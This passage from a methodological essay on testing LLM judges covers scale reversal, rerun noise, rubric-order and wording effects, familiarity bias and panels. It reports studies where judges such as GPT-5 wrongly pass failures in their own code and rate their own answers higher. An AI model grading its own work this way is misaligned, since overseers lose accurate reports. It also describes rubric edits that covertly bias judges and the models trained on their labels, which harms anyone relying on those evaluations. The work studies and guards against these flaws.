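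The right verdict should be a pass as often as a failure, and each answer should be shown first as often as second. Asgari and colleagues calculate that one rubric, which passed only 5.6% of correct reports, would still be 89% accurate on a set in which nine reports in ten were flawed. The tester should report every combination of verdicts, as in the tables for HealthBench and SciQ, because an average may not reveal that a judge fails everything. Even 100 conflict items are too few to distinguish two judges that differ by a few points.

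## Change the wording or numbering but not the meaning

A judge that follows its rubric should change its verdict when the rubric's meaning changes, and keep it when only the form changes. Conflict items test the first requirement. To test the second, the tester rewords the rubric, lists its score levels in another order or gives the levels different numbers, so that every text still deserves the same verdict as before. (Uyar's paraphrased rubrics were a small test of this kind.)

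| What the judge goes by | Rubric changes in meaning | Rubric changes only in form |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the rubric | New verdict | Same verdict |
| A fixed preference for certain text | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Habits about numbers, positions or phrasing | Unpredictable | Often a new verdict |

This test can detect a judge whose verdicts depend on features of the prompt that should be irrelevant. But a judge that ignores the rubric and follows a fixed preference passes as easily as one that follows the rubric, so the test is only useful alongside conflict items.

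### Turn the scale upside down

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scoring scale. In the normal prompt, 1 means very poor and 5 means excellent. In the reversed prompt, 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor, and everything else stays the same. A program then converts each reversed score back by subtracting it from 6, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. (On a ten-point scale, it subtracts from 11.)

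Suppose a judge would otherwise give a summary 3.5 on the normal scale, but its habit of writing high numbers adds half a point to every score. With the normal prompt, it writes 4. On the reversed scale, it would otherwise write 2.5, but the habit raises this to 3, which converts back to 3 on the normal scale. The score has dropped by a point, although the summary and the meaning of the rubric are the same.

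Judges also change some scores when nothing in the prompt changes. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal prompt twice and used the agreement between those two runs as a baseline:

$$\text{deficit} = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

$A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of items with the same result in both normal runs, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share with the same result in a normal run and a reversed run after conversion. Two of the judges had the following results on SummEval, the set of news summaries.

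| Judge | Agreement on a plain repeat | Agreement after reversal | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |

(The last deficit differs from the subtraction because of rounding.) The reversal accounts for most of Gemma's score changes, since Gemma hardly ever changed a score on a plain repeat. GPT-5.4 looks about as steady as Gemma after reversal, but it changed 14% of its scores on a repeat with an identical prompt.

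Both judges clearly responded to the reversed scale. A judge that ignored it would write the same number both times, so only its 3s would match after conversion. But the measure counts only exact matches here, so it does not show whether the changed scores moved by one point or four.

Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the deficits were as follows.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
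|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

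Of the 35 deficits, 34 are positive and 30 exceed 0.02, the size Kim and colleagues treat as practically meaningful. The deficits vary a lot between judges. Rankings changed much less than individual scores. On SummEval, reversing the scale changed the order of the summarizing systems barely more than rerunning the same prompt did, except with GPT-4o-mini.

The last three rows are less certain because Kim and colleagues ran only the open-weight judges at full scale. The three proprietary models' deficits are all multiples of about 1/60 on RewardBench and about 1/120 on BiGGen-Bench, which suggests samples of roughly 60 and 120 items. GPT-5.4's RewardBench deficit of 0.017 would then be a difference of one item. The SummEval samples were probably larger, since a separate check of GPT-4o-mini used 1,413 scores, though the summaries covered only 30 articles.

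The size of the deficit also depends on the criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency, which is whether the summary's claims match the article. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with its largest deficit on consistency. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they can check a text against a source, because otherwise they have to construct a standard as they go. This does not fit the BiGGen-Bench results for safety, which had the second-largest average deficit although its criteria are fairly explicit.

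### How much changes on a plain rerun

The baseline is essential because reruns can change many verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts, judging each pair in both orders. Its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero, so in principle it should have given the same output every time. Yet an identical rerun changed the outcome (a win for one model, a win for the other, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

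Most of the changes were in close comparisons. Where another run had ended in an exact tie, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% where one answer was clearly ahead. Rerunning changed 18% to 21% of outcomes when the prompt had the judge reason first, and 2% to 7% when it asked for the verdict alone. The steadier verdicts were not necessarily better, since asking for the verdict alone also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% with the original criteria.

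Other judges are much more repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, always with the answers in the same order. Between two typical runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% on each of two benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. On comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed at least once across the ten runs, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari's rates are probably lower than Yorke's partly because many of Ayyagari's comparisons had a clearer winner, since the fixed opponent was an old version of GPT-4.

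Ayyagari suspects that the cause lies in how cloud providers run the models. Servers process many requests together, which can slightly change the rounding in the calculations, and a tiny difference can then tip a close choice between two tokens. A higher temperature adds deliberate randomness on top. In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI judges departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of runs at the default temperature, and in 2.8% and 7.9% at zero. (Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers, so position effects may have contributed to the first figure.)

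Conflict items need the same baseline, because a plain rerun can reverse some of those verdicts too.

### A noisy judge can look steady

If a judge often disagrees with itself on the same prompt, its agreement can't fall much further when the prompt changes, so the deficit can miss a real change in scores. For example, a judge might score a summary 4 half the time and 5 half the time with the normal prompt, but always give the equivalent of 4 with the reversed prompt. Two normal runs agree 50% of the time, and so do a normal and a reversed run. The deficit is therefore zero, even though the average score has dropped by half a point.

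Repeating both versions of the prompt solves this. Let $p_s$ be the probability that the judge gives score $s$ with the original prompt and $q_s$ the probability with the changed one. If runs are independent, two original runs agree with probability $\sum_s p_s^2$, two changed runs with probability $\sum_s q_s^2$, and one of each with probability $\sum_s p_s q_s$. The average of the two repeat rates minus the mixed rate is

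$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_s p_s^2 + \sum_s q_s^2\right) - \sum_s p_s q_s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s (p_s - q_s)^2$$

This is zero only if the judge gives every score with the same probability under both prompts. In the example it comes to 0.25.

When Yorke added a description of the task as coding assistance, 23.3% of outcomes differed from those under the default prompt. Plain reruns changed 21.2% of outcomes with the default prompt and 17.7% with the new one. Yorke used the average of these two rates as the baseline, and the excess over it is only 3.8 points. Kim and colleagues repeated the reversed prompt for GPT-4o-mini on SummEval, and the model's deficit fell only from 25.2 to 23.4 points, so noise on the unfamiliar scale explains little of the deficit.

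Even the better baseline gives small numbers for a very noisy judge. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of how judges respond to new wording, therefore does not interpret any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. GPT-5.4's repeat agreement of 0.862 on SummEval would fall below that threshold. Its deficit of 0.042 may mean that number habits affect it less than they affect Gemma, or that noise hides part of the effect.

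### Number habits are different from a taste for certain text

A large deficit shows that a judge relies partly on the numbers themselves. This habit presumably comes from training, since a high score usually means something good in ordinary writing, as in five-star reviews. But it differs from a training preference, meaning a tendency to favor certain text. A judge that scored only by length would have a deficit of zero, because it would give a long summary 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed scale, which both mean excellent.

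This test cannot show whether a judge prefers long, friendly or familiar answers. But if a judge's scores depend on which end of the scale is high, some of its failures on conflict items may come from the numbering rather than from a preference that opposes the rubric. The tester can check this by running the same conflict items with both scale directions.

Averaging the two directions should remove a constant number habit. If the judge's assessment of a text is $q$ and the habit adds $b$ to every number it writes, the normal score is $q + b$. The reversed score is $(6 - q) + b$, which converts back to $q - b$, so the average of the two is $q$. The habit may be stronger in one direction than the other, in which case only part of it cancels.

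Averaging both directions improved agreement with human scores over a single normal run in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, raising Kendall's tau by 0.003 to 0.040. For nine of these, the 95% interval excluded zero. On the three benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases, by at most 3.3 percentage points.

Two runs are usually better than one regardless of direction, so a fairer test compares one run in each direction with two runs in the same direction. Kim and colleagues made this comparison for the four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. One run in each direction did not clearly beat both alternatives (two normal runs and two reversed runs) in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma on RewardBench, mixing directions beat two normal runs by 2.8 points but two reversed runs by only 0.2, so Gemma seems simply to have done better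 with the reversed scale there. Averaging the two directions is thus a sensible way to avoid depending on an arbitrary choice of scale, but it does not reliably make the judge more accurate than the same number of runs in one direction.

### The order of the score levels

Scoring one text at a time avoids the position effect between two answers, but a rubric that describes each score is itself a list of options. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that the order of this list affects how closely a judge's scores match people's. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) then measured which positions judges favor. It listed five score levels in ten orders, keeping each number with its usual description, so that every score appeared twice in every position. Across these orders, a judge with no position preference would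 choose each position 20% of the time.

On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B did the reverse, choosing the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The direction of the bias depends on the judge, so no single option order avoids it for all of them.

This makes scale reversal harder to interpret, because reversing a scale requires changing the order of either the numbers or the descriptions. Some of the deficits that Kim and colleagues found may therefore come from position. A good control would list the normal scale from 5 down to 1. "Excellent" then comes first, as it does on a reversed scale that counts up from 1, but it keeps its usual number. If the scores change about as much as they did under reversal, position is the more likely cause.

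When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt avoids this.

Telling the judges to ignore the order of the score levels made almost no difference. Giving them two scored examples, one from each end of the scale, reduced their position bias by about a third. Averaging scores over different orders helped more. Using three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten orders gave, while repeating the same order ten times gave only 8% of it.

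Xu and colleagues also report that averaging scores over orders changed which of four candidate texts scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. This probably overstates the effect of position, because the top text changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias. Four texts with whole-number scores often tie for first, and averaging over ten orders can break those ties.

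### New wording for the same instruction

Wording is harder to test than numbering, because two phrasings rarely mean exactly the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues kept the differences small, as between "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", which both take a yes-or-no answer. They gave 25 judges 880 items in two wordings each, and repeated one of the wordings as a baseline. These are the average losses in agreement, excluding judges that were too inconsistent when the same wording was repeated.

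| Task | Agreement lost through new wording |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 0.057 |
| Choose the better of two answers | 0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 0.034 |

Coherence had the largest loss, as it often did under scale reversal. This was still true when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced its scores to two categories, so the five-point scale does not fully explain the loss. The judges also varied widely, with Llama 3 8B losing 0.332 on coherence and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 0.062. When related models from the same developer were grouped together, only the losses on coherence and factuality were clearly above 0.02.

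*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. It measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement was 0.89 across five identical runs and averaged 0.40 across five reworded prompts, according to the paper's table, although its text gives 0.24. Human raters who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The LLM judges' agreement across rewordings was highest on whether an answer stayed within the evidence (0.69) and among the lowest on the general quality of a chatbot's answer (0.28).

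But some of their rewordings may have changed the task. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a stricter standard. A judge that passes a dense but intelligible reply under the first prompt and fails it under the second may be following its instructions closely. People who compared the prompts rated them 76 out of 100 for equivalence, so the drop from 0.89 probably reflects both sensitivity to wording and differences in meaning. The human raters' steadier scores suggest the differences in meaning were not the main cause.

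### When an edit shifts the verdicts in one direction

Averaging over several wordings would mostly remove random variation in a judge's verdicts, but some edits push the verdicts consistently in one direction. *When Rubrics Backfire*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that natural-looking rubric edits can do this while keeping the stated criteria. The edited rubrics passed the usual validation and did not hurt benchmark results, but they lowered the judge's accuracy by up to 27.9% on the kind of material the edits affected. Models trained on preference labels from judges using these rubrics acquired the same bias.

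A judge can respond strongly to its prompt without following it. If its verdicts change after a rubric edit, a tester might conclude that the judge follows its instructions, even when the change has nothing to do with what the instructions mean. An apparent training preference may also come from the rubric's phrasing. Running the same items with an independently written version of the rubric would help distinguish training preferences from effects of phrasing.

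Because the edits left benchmark results intact, a tester should check every new version of a rubric on human-labeled texts from the domain where the judge will be used. The direction of the changes is as informative as their number. In Yorke's plain rerun, the 105 changed outcomes split 56 to 49. If a supposedly harmless edit changed 105 outcomes and 90 favored the same model or kind of answer, rerun noise would be a very unlikely explanation.

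## Hold quality fixed and vary how familiar the text is

The tests so far changed the prompt and kept the texts the same. A tester can look directly for a preference for familiar text by keeping the prompt fixed and comparing equally good texts that differ in how predictable they are to the judge. Training makes some text more predictable to a model, including the kind of answer it learned to write. If the judge scores such text higher than its quality deserves, it has a familiarity bias.

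Quality has to stay fixed because predictable text is often more fluent. A judge whose scores fall as perplexity rises may simply be grading well, so the test is whether its scores fall more steeply than people's do. With a human score for each text, a tester can fit

$$\text{judge score} = a + b \times \text{human score} + c \times \ln(\text{perplexity})$$

A negative $c$ means that the judge gives lower scores to less predictable text of the same human-rated quality. Suppose $c$ is −0.3, and people gave the same rating to two answers with perplexities of 4 and 8. The judge would then score the less predictable answer about 0.2 points lower ($0.3 \times \ln 2$).

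A model's own answers are usually very predictable to it, so familiarity could also explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs relative to those of unrelated models. Most of the recent evidence comes from studies of self-preference, which could also have several other causes.

### Early evidence from summaries and chatbot answers

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate the news summaries in SummEval, which experts had already rated. They grouped the summaries by rating and computed the average perplexity of each group, using an older OpenAI model as a stand-in for GPT-4. These are the averages for coherence.

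| Coherence rating | Perplexity, grouped by GPT-4's ratings | Perplexity, grouped by experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

Texts that GPT-4 rated 5 had a perplexity 2.81 lower than texts it rated 2, while the difference for the experts' ratings was only 0.44. For fluency, the two differences were nearly equal (1.44 and 1.32), so GPT-4 differed from the experts mainly on criteria where predictable wording should matter less.

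However, this comparison doesn't hold quality fixed. If GPT-4 gave fewer 5s than the experts did, the texts it scored 5 would be better on average and probably more predictable, even if GPT-4 and the experts valued the same things.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first appeared in 2024) used pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on. GPT-4 showed strong self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

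To find out why judges do this, Wataoka and colleagues tested six open models as judges and sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the judges favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. The researchers concluded that perplexity, rather than authorship, explains the preference.

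That conclusion rests on weak judges such as Vicuna-13B. The perplexity test left out GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. The comparison with people is also flawed because noise in individual votes pulls their choices towards 50-50 at every level of perplexity. A judge with the same preferences but more consistent verdicts would therefore appear more influenced by perplexity than people are.

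### Self-preference when a program knows the right verdict

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses criteria that a program can check, which avoids disputes over human ratings of which answer was better. Twelve models wrote answers, and each model then judged all of them. One benchmark, IFEval, has instructions such as "no commas". In another, LiveCodeBench, the models write code and the judge decides whether it passes a given test. A program runs the same test, which shows with certainty whether the judge was wrong.

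Their measure uses only criteria that an answer really fails. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of model $G$'s failures that judge $J$ wrongly passes, and let $S$ be the set of models from other families. The self-preference ratio is

$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G \in S} O(J,G)}$$

For example, a judge might wrongly pass 6 of the 20 failures in its own answers (30%), 5 of 50 failures by one unrelated model (10%) and 10 of 50 by another (20%). The average for the unrelated models is 15%, so the ratio is 2. A judge that passed 30% of every model's failures would have a ratio of 1, because it is equally lenient to all of them.

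These are the results for five of the judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

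GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also had by far the highest ratio. Its own code failed 337 tests, and as a judge it passed 128 of those failures. These errors hardly lower its accuracy because they are few among nearly 70,000 verdicts. The ratio is so high because GPT-5 passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, and dividing by such a small rate gives a large number.

The effect on GPT-5's own score is smaller. Each model faced 5,685 tests, so 128 wrong passes add 2.3 percentage points. For an unrelated model that fails 15% of the tests, GPT-5's wrong passes would add about 0.3 points. The ratio can also make a judge look better than it is. Llama 4 Maverick passed more than three quarters of its own failures, twice GPT-5's rate, but its ratio is only 1.34 because it also passed most of the other models' failures. A tester should report both rates along with the ratio.

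No program can check the HealthBench criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five of the judges as the standard. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54 (8.3% against 5.4%). After an adjustment for its general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself four to five extra points out of 100. Most other judges had ratios close to 1, and Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.71, was harder on itself than on others.

On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria or gave a score. So a checklist helps, but an exact criterion in the prompt does not guarantee that a judge will apply it equally to its own answers and those of other models.

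### Better answers, subtler mistakes and shared blind spots

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how badly this can distort a measurement of bias. They had judges from four open model families compare answers from all four, though no judge saw an answer it had written. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, which holds quality fixed, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 percentage points, and all four families had a bias of between 3.4 and 8.4 points. When they instead measured how much more support a family's judges gave to its own answers than to other answers, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none, because Qwen models wrote the strongest answers and Yi models the weakest.

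Pombal and colleagues' ratio avoids this problem by counting only failures, but a strong programmer's bugs tend to be harder to spot. Of the tests that GPT-5's code failed, 65% involved code that the twelve judges found hard to grade, compared with 19% for the small Gemma 4B. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, on tests that both models' code had failed, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 5.45 (95% interval 3.07 to 12.80). The original ratio was therefore probably high in large part because it included weaker models, whose bugs are easier to find. But a judge that passes its own failures five times as often as a comparable model's still has a serious problem.

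The problem might be a repeated misunderstanding rather than a preference. If GPT-5 misunderstood something when it wrote the code, it may misunderstand the same thing when it reads the code and miss the bug. Comparing programs that fail the same tests doesn't rule this out, because they can fail through different bugs. GPT-5 was also nearly 12 times as likely to pass failing code by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as failing code by an unrelated model. A tendency to miss the same bugs would explain that, but so would a shared style. Judges from different model families also tended to pass the same failing code, so many models miss some of the same bugs.

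One way to tell a blind spot from a preference is to give the judge the correct output or point out the bug in its prompt. If the judge's self-preference then disappears, a blind spot is the more likely cause. Zheng and colleagues' GPT-4 judge accepted far fewer wrong mathematics answers once it had a reference solution. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality, especially on hard questions.

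### How much familiarity explains

The best recent support for familiarity comes from Awuni and colleagues. Answers from a judge's own family were much more predictable to that judge, with perplexities of about 2, compared with about 4 for other families' answers. In a statistical model of the verdicts, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, when the team controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge.

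This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because some quality the judge values, such as clear structure, might make an answer both more predictable and better in the judge's view. The team also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer. Quality that people can see is a less likely explanation, because adding human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the coefficient (0.370 without them, 0.382 with them). But the two human raters agreed on only 66.5% of pairs, so they may have missed smaller differences in quality.

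Pombal and colleagues also tested familiarity by sorting all the texts into quarters by perplexity for each of their nine open-weight judges, then computing the self-preference ratio within each quarter. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 among about equally predictable texts. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval.

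Some self-preference remained on LiveCodeBench, although the interval is wide (1.10 to 2.61). On HealthBench it was tiny, and on IFEval there was no sign of it. Texts within a quarter still vary in perplexity, and a judge's own answers may be the most predictable among them. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative. GPT-5, the judge with the most self-preference, was again missing because its probabilities were unavailable.

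Translation can change how familiar a text is while keeping its content almost the same. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency*, used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Judges compared a right answer with a wrong one, only one of which was in English. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was right, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore language.

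Perplexity explained only part of this. Its correlation with the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so the two shared roughly 9% to 16% of their variance. Adding the language to the statistical model explained more, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The correlation probably understates the role of familiarity, because GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers in the judge's style before the team measured their perplexity, which added noise. Some judges did little better than chance even when both answers were in Yoruba, so they may have avoided Yoruba answers because they could not understand them.

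### Does the judge know which text is its own?

A judge could also favor a text because it recognizes the text as its own. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each text, then computed the ratio separately for the texts they recognized and those they didn't.

| Benchmark | Own text, recognized | Own text, not recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
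| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On LiveCodeBench, the judges were lenient only towards code that they recognized as their own. This fits self-recognition as the cause, but a judge may label a text as its own because the text resembles what the judge would write, which is close to what familiarity means. It may also do so because it already rates the text highly, in which case recognition would not explain the leniency.

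Chae and colleagues separated authorship from writing style by having models select story elements instead of writing text. Ten models each chose 20 elements from a fixed list of 200, and then all ten scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality. Since the wording came from the list, the only clue to a selection's author was which elements it contained. A simple classifier still identified the author 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

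Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average, and Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point. But most other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points among the eight judges that used the scale properly. With the other two included, it was 0.18, but not significant in a statistical model that let the effect differ between judges. Self-preference varied a lot between judges, so the near-zero average may hide effects in opposite directions.

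The team then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Calling a selection "your own" instead of "another language model's" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made it. On research proposals, the same change raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the score for feasibility.

Labels can therefore bias a judge even when the text is the same. Chae and colleagues also see their results as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. That argument is weaker, because they didn't measure perplexity, and familiar ideas are not the same as familiar wording. The experiment deliberately removed differences in how the texts read, so its results are equally consistent with a bias that depends on those differences.

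These explanations are compatible. Familiarity probably explains much of the bias towards related models when open judges compare chatbot answers. When GPT-5 judges code, subtle bugs and shared blind spots seem at least as likely as familiarity, which nobody has been able to test in that setting.

### What the test requires

To measure how familiar a text is to the judge, a tester needs the probabilities that the judge assigns to each of the text's tokens. The tester also needs quality labels from people or a program, because without them a preference for better text looks like bias. The answers need to come from several model families, since authorship and familiarity hardly vary within one family.

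In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models. They fitted a regression that predicts a judge's score from the human score, with one extra term for the judge's own answers and another for answers from its model family. For example, if the judge's score is 0.8 times the human score, plus 0.25 for its own answers, then when people rate two answers 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other. The 0.25 is the self-preference, and a user can subtract it from the scores the judge later gives its own answers on similar material.

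In their data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The effects were small, but some were about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could change a ranking.

A tester can check for the effect of familiarity by adding the logarithm of perplexity to this regression. If the coefficient for the judge's own answers then shrinks towards zero, predictability is a plausible explanation for the judge's preference for them. If the human ratings are noisy, the regression will not fully adjust for quality, and real differences in quality will show up as bias. Using several raters per answer reduces this problem. Length and style need their own terms too, since a judge that scores long answers higher than people do will seem to favor whichever model writes them.

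A controlled experiment would be more convincing than any regression. Awuni and colleagues point out that a direct test has to vary a text's predictability while holding its quality fixed. A tester could take answers to ordinary questions and have a model from another family reword each one, keeping the facts and approximate length the same. People would confirm that the two versions are equally good, and the tester would keep only the pairs whose perplexity under the judge clearly differs. The judge would then compare each pair in both orders. Without a familiarity bias, it should choose the more predictable version about half the time.

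### When the judge is closed

When the judge is a closed model, perplexity has to come from another model, as in Stureborg and colleagues' study. That perplexity can show whether the judge prefers ordinary wording, but it is likely to miss a preference for the judge's own style.

Self-preference is still measurable. Pombal and colleagues could include GPT-5 and Claude because their ratio requires only verdicts and known errors. If there are no known errors, the tester can compare how different judges treat the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight recent models and 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. If the other seven models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2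 positions.

All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias (+2.94) and Qwen3.8-27B the smallest (+0.32). Claude Opus 5's bias was only +0.97, but it could hardly have been higher, because the outside judges already placed its answers second on average and it placed them first almost every time. The measure can therefore understate the bias of judges whose answers are very good.

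Showing the models' names reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 positions. This need not contradict the effect of labels in Chae and colleagues' study, because the label "your own" identifies the judge as the author, whereas a product name does so only if the judge knows its own name. Hiding names is not enough to remove self-preference.

The rubric made little difference either. The average bias was +1.26 when Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria from the prompt. This is weaker evidence against rubrics than it appears, because the judges did not have to follow their criterion scores when they ranked the answers. A fairer test would require them to. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges disagree about their own work, but not which judge is right.

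### What a panel of judges can fix

A common remedy is to replace the judge with a panel of models from different families and take the majority verdict. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a panel of five cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18 and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the panel made no clear difference for any of the five.

The remaining 4.18 isn't all self-preference, since GPT-5 had only one of the panel's five votes. The panel's ratio for Llama 4 Maverick's code was 0.48, far below 1, probably because that code's bugs were easier to find than the other models'. GPT-5's subtler bugs would raise its ratio.

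A panel helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

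For the same reason, a panel cannot remove a preference that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' ratings of a text's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Averaging more judges of this kind would only measure length more precisely. Only human or program-checked labels can reveal such a problem, so a panel does not replace them.

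The choice of judges also affects the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel that had one judge from every candidate's family with panels that had a judge from only one of the two candidates' families, and the winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons. A panel should therefore include a judge from each candidate's family or from none of them, and the tester should check whether the ranking changes when any one judge is removed.

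## Compare the model before and after preference training

The tests so far examine only a finished model, so they can't identify which stage of training produced the result. Conflict items can show that something in a judge's weights conflicts with the prompt, and perplexity can show that a text is familiar to the judge. But a judge's preference for warm answers, for example, may come from RLHF, because warm answers usually won in the preference data, or it may come from earlier training, either from pretraining documents that linked warmth with praise or from imitating warm answers during instruction tuning.

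The direct test is to run the same prompts on successive checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that its developer saves between training stages. If a bias is absent after instruction tuning but present after preference training, preference training is the likely cause. If the base model (the model after pretraining alone) already has the bias, preference training may have strengthened it but did not create it.

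### A cleaner measure than perplexity

Perplexity reflects every stage of training, so its close match with some of the human ratings in Murugadoss and colleagues' study could have come entirely from what the models learned about ordinary prose in pretraining. To isolate the effect of preference training, a tester can compare the probability the model assigns to a text before and after that stage.

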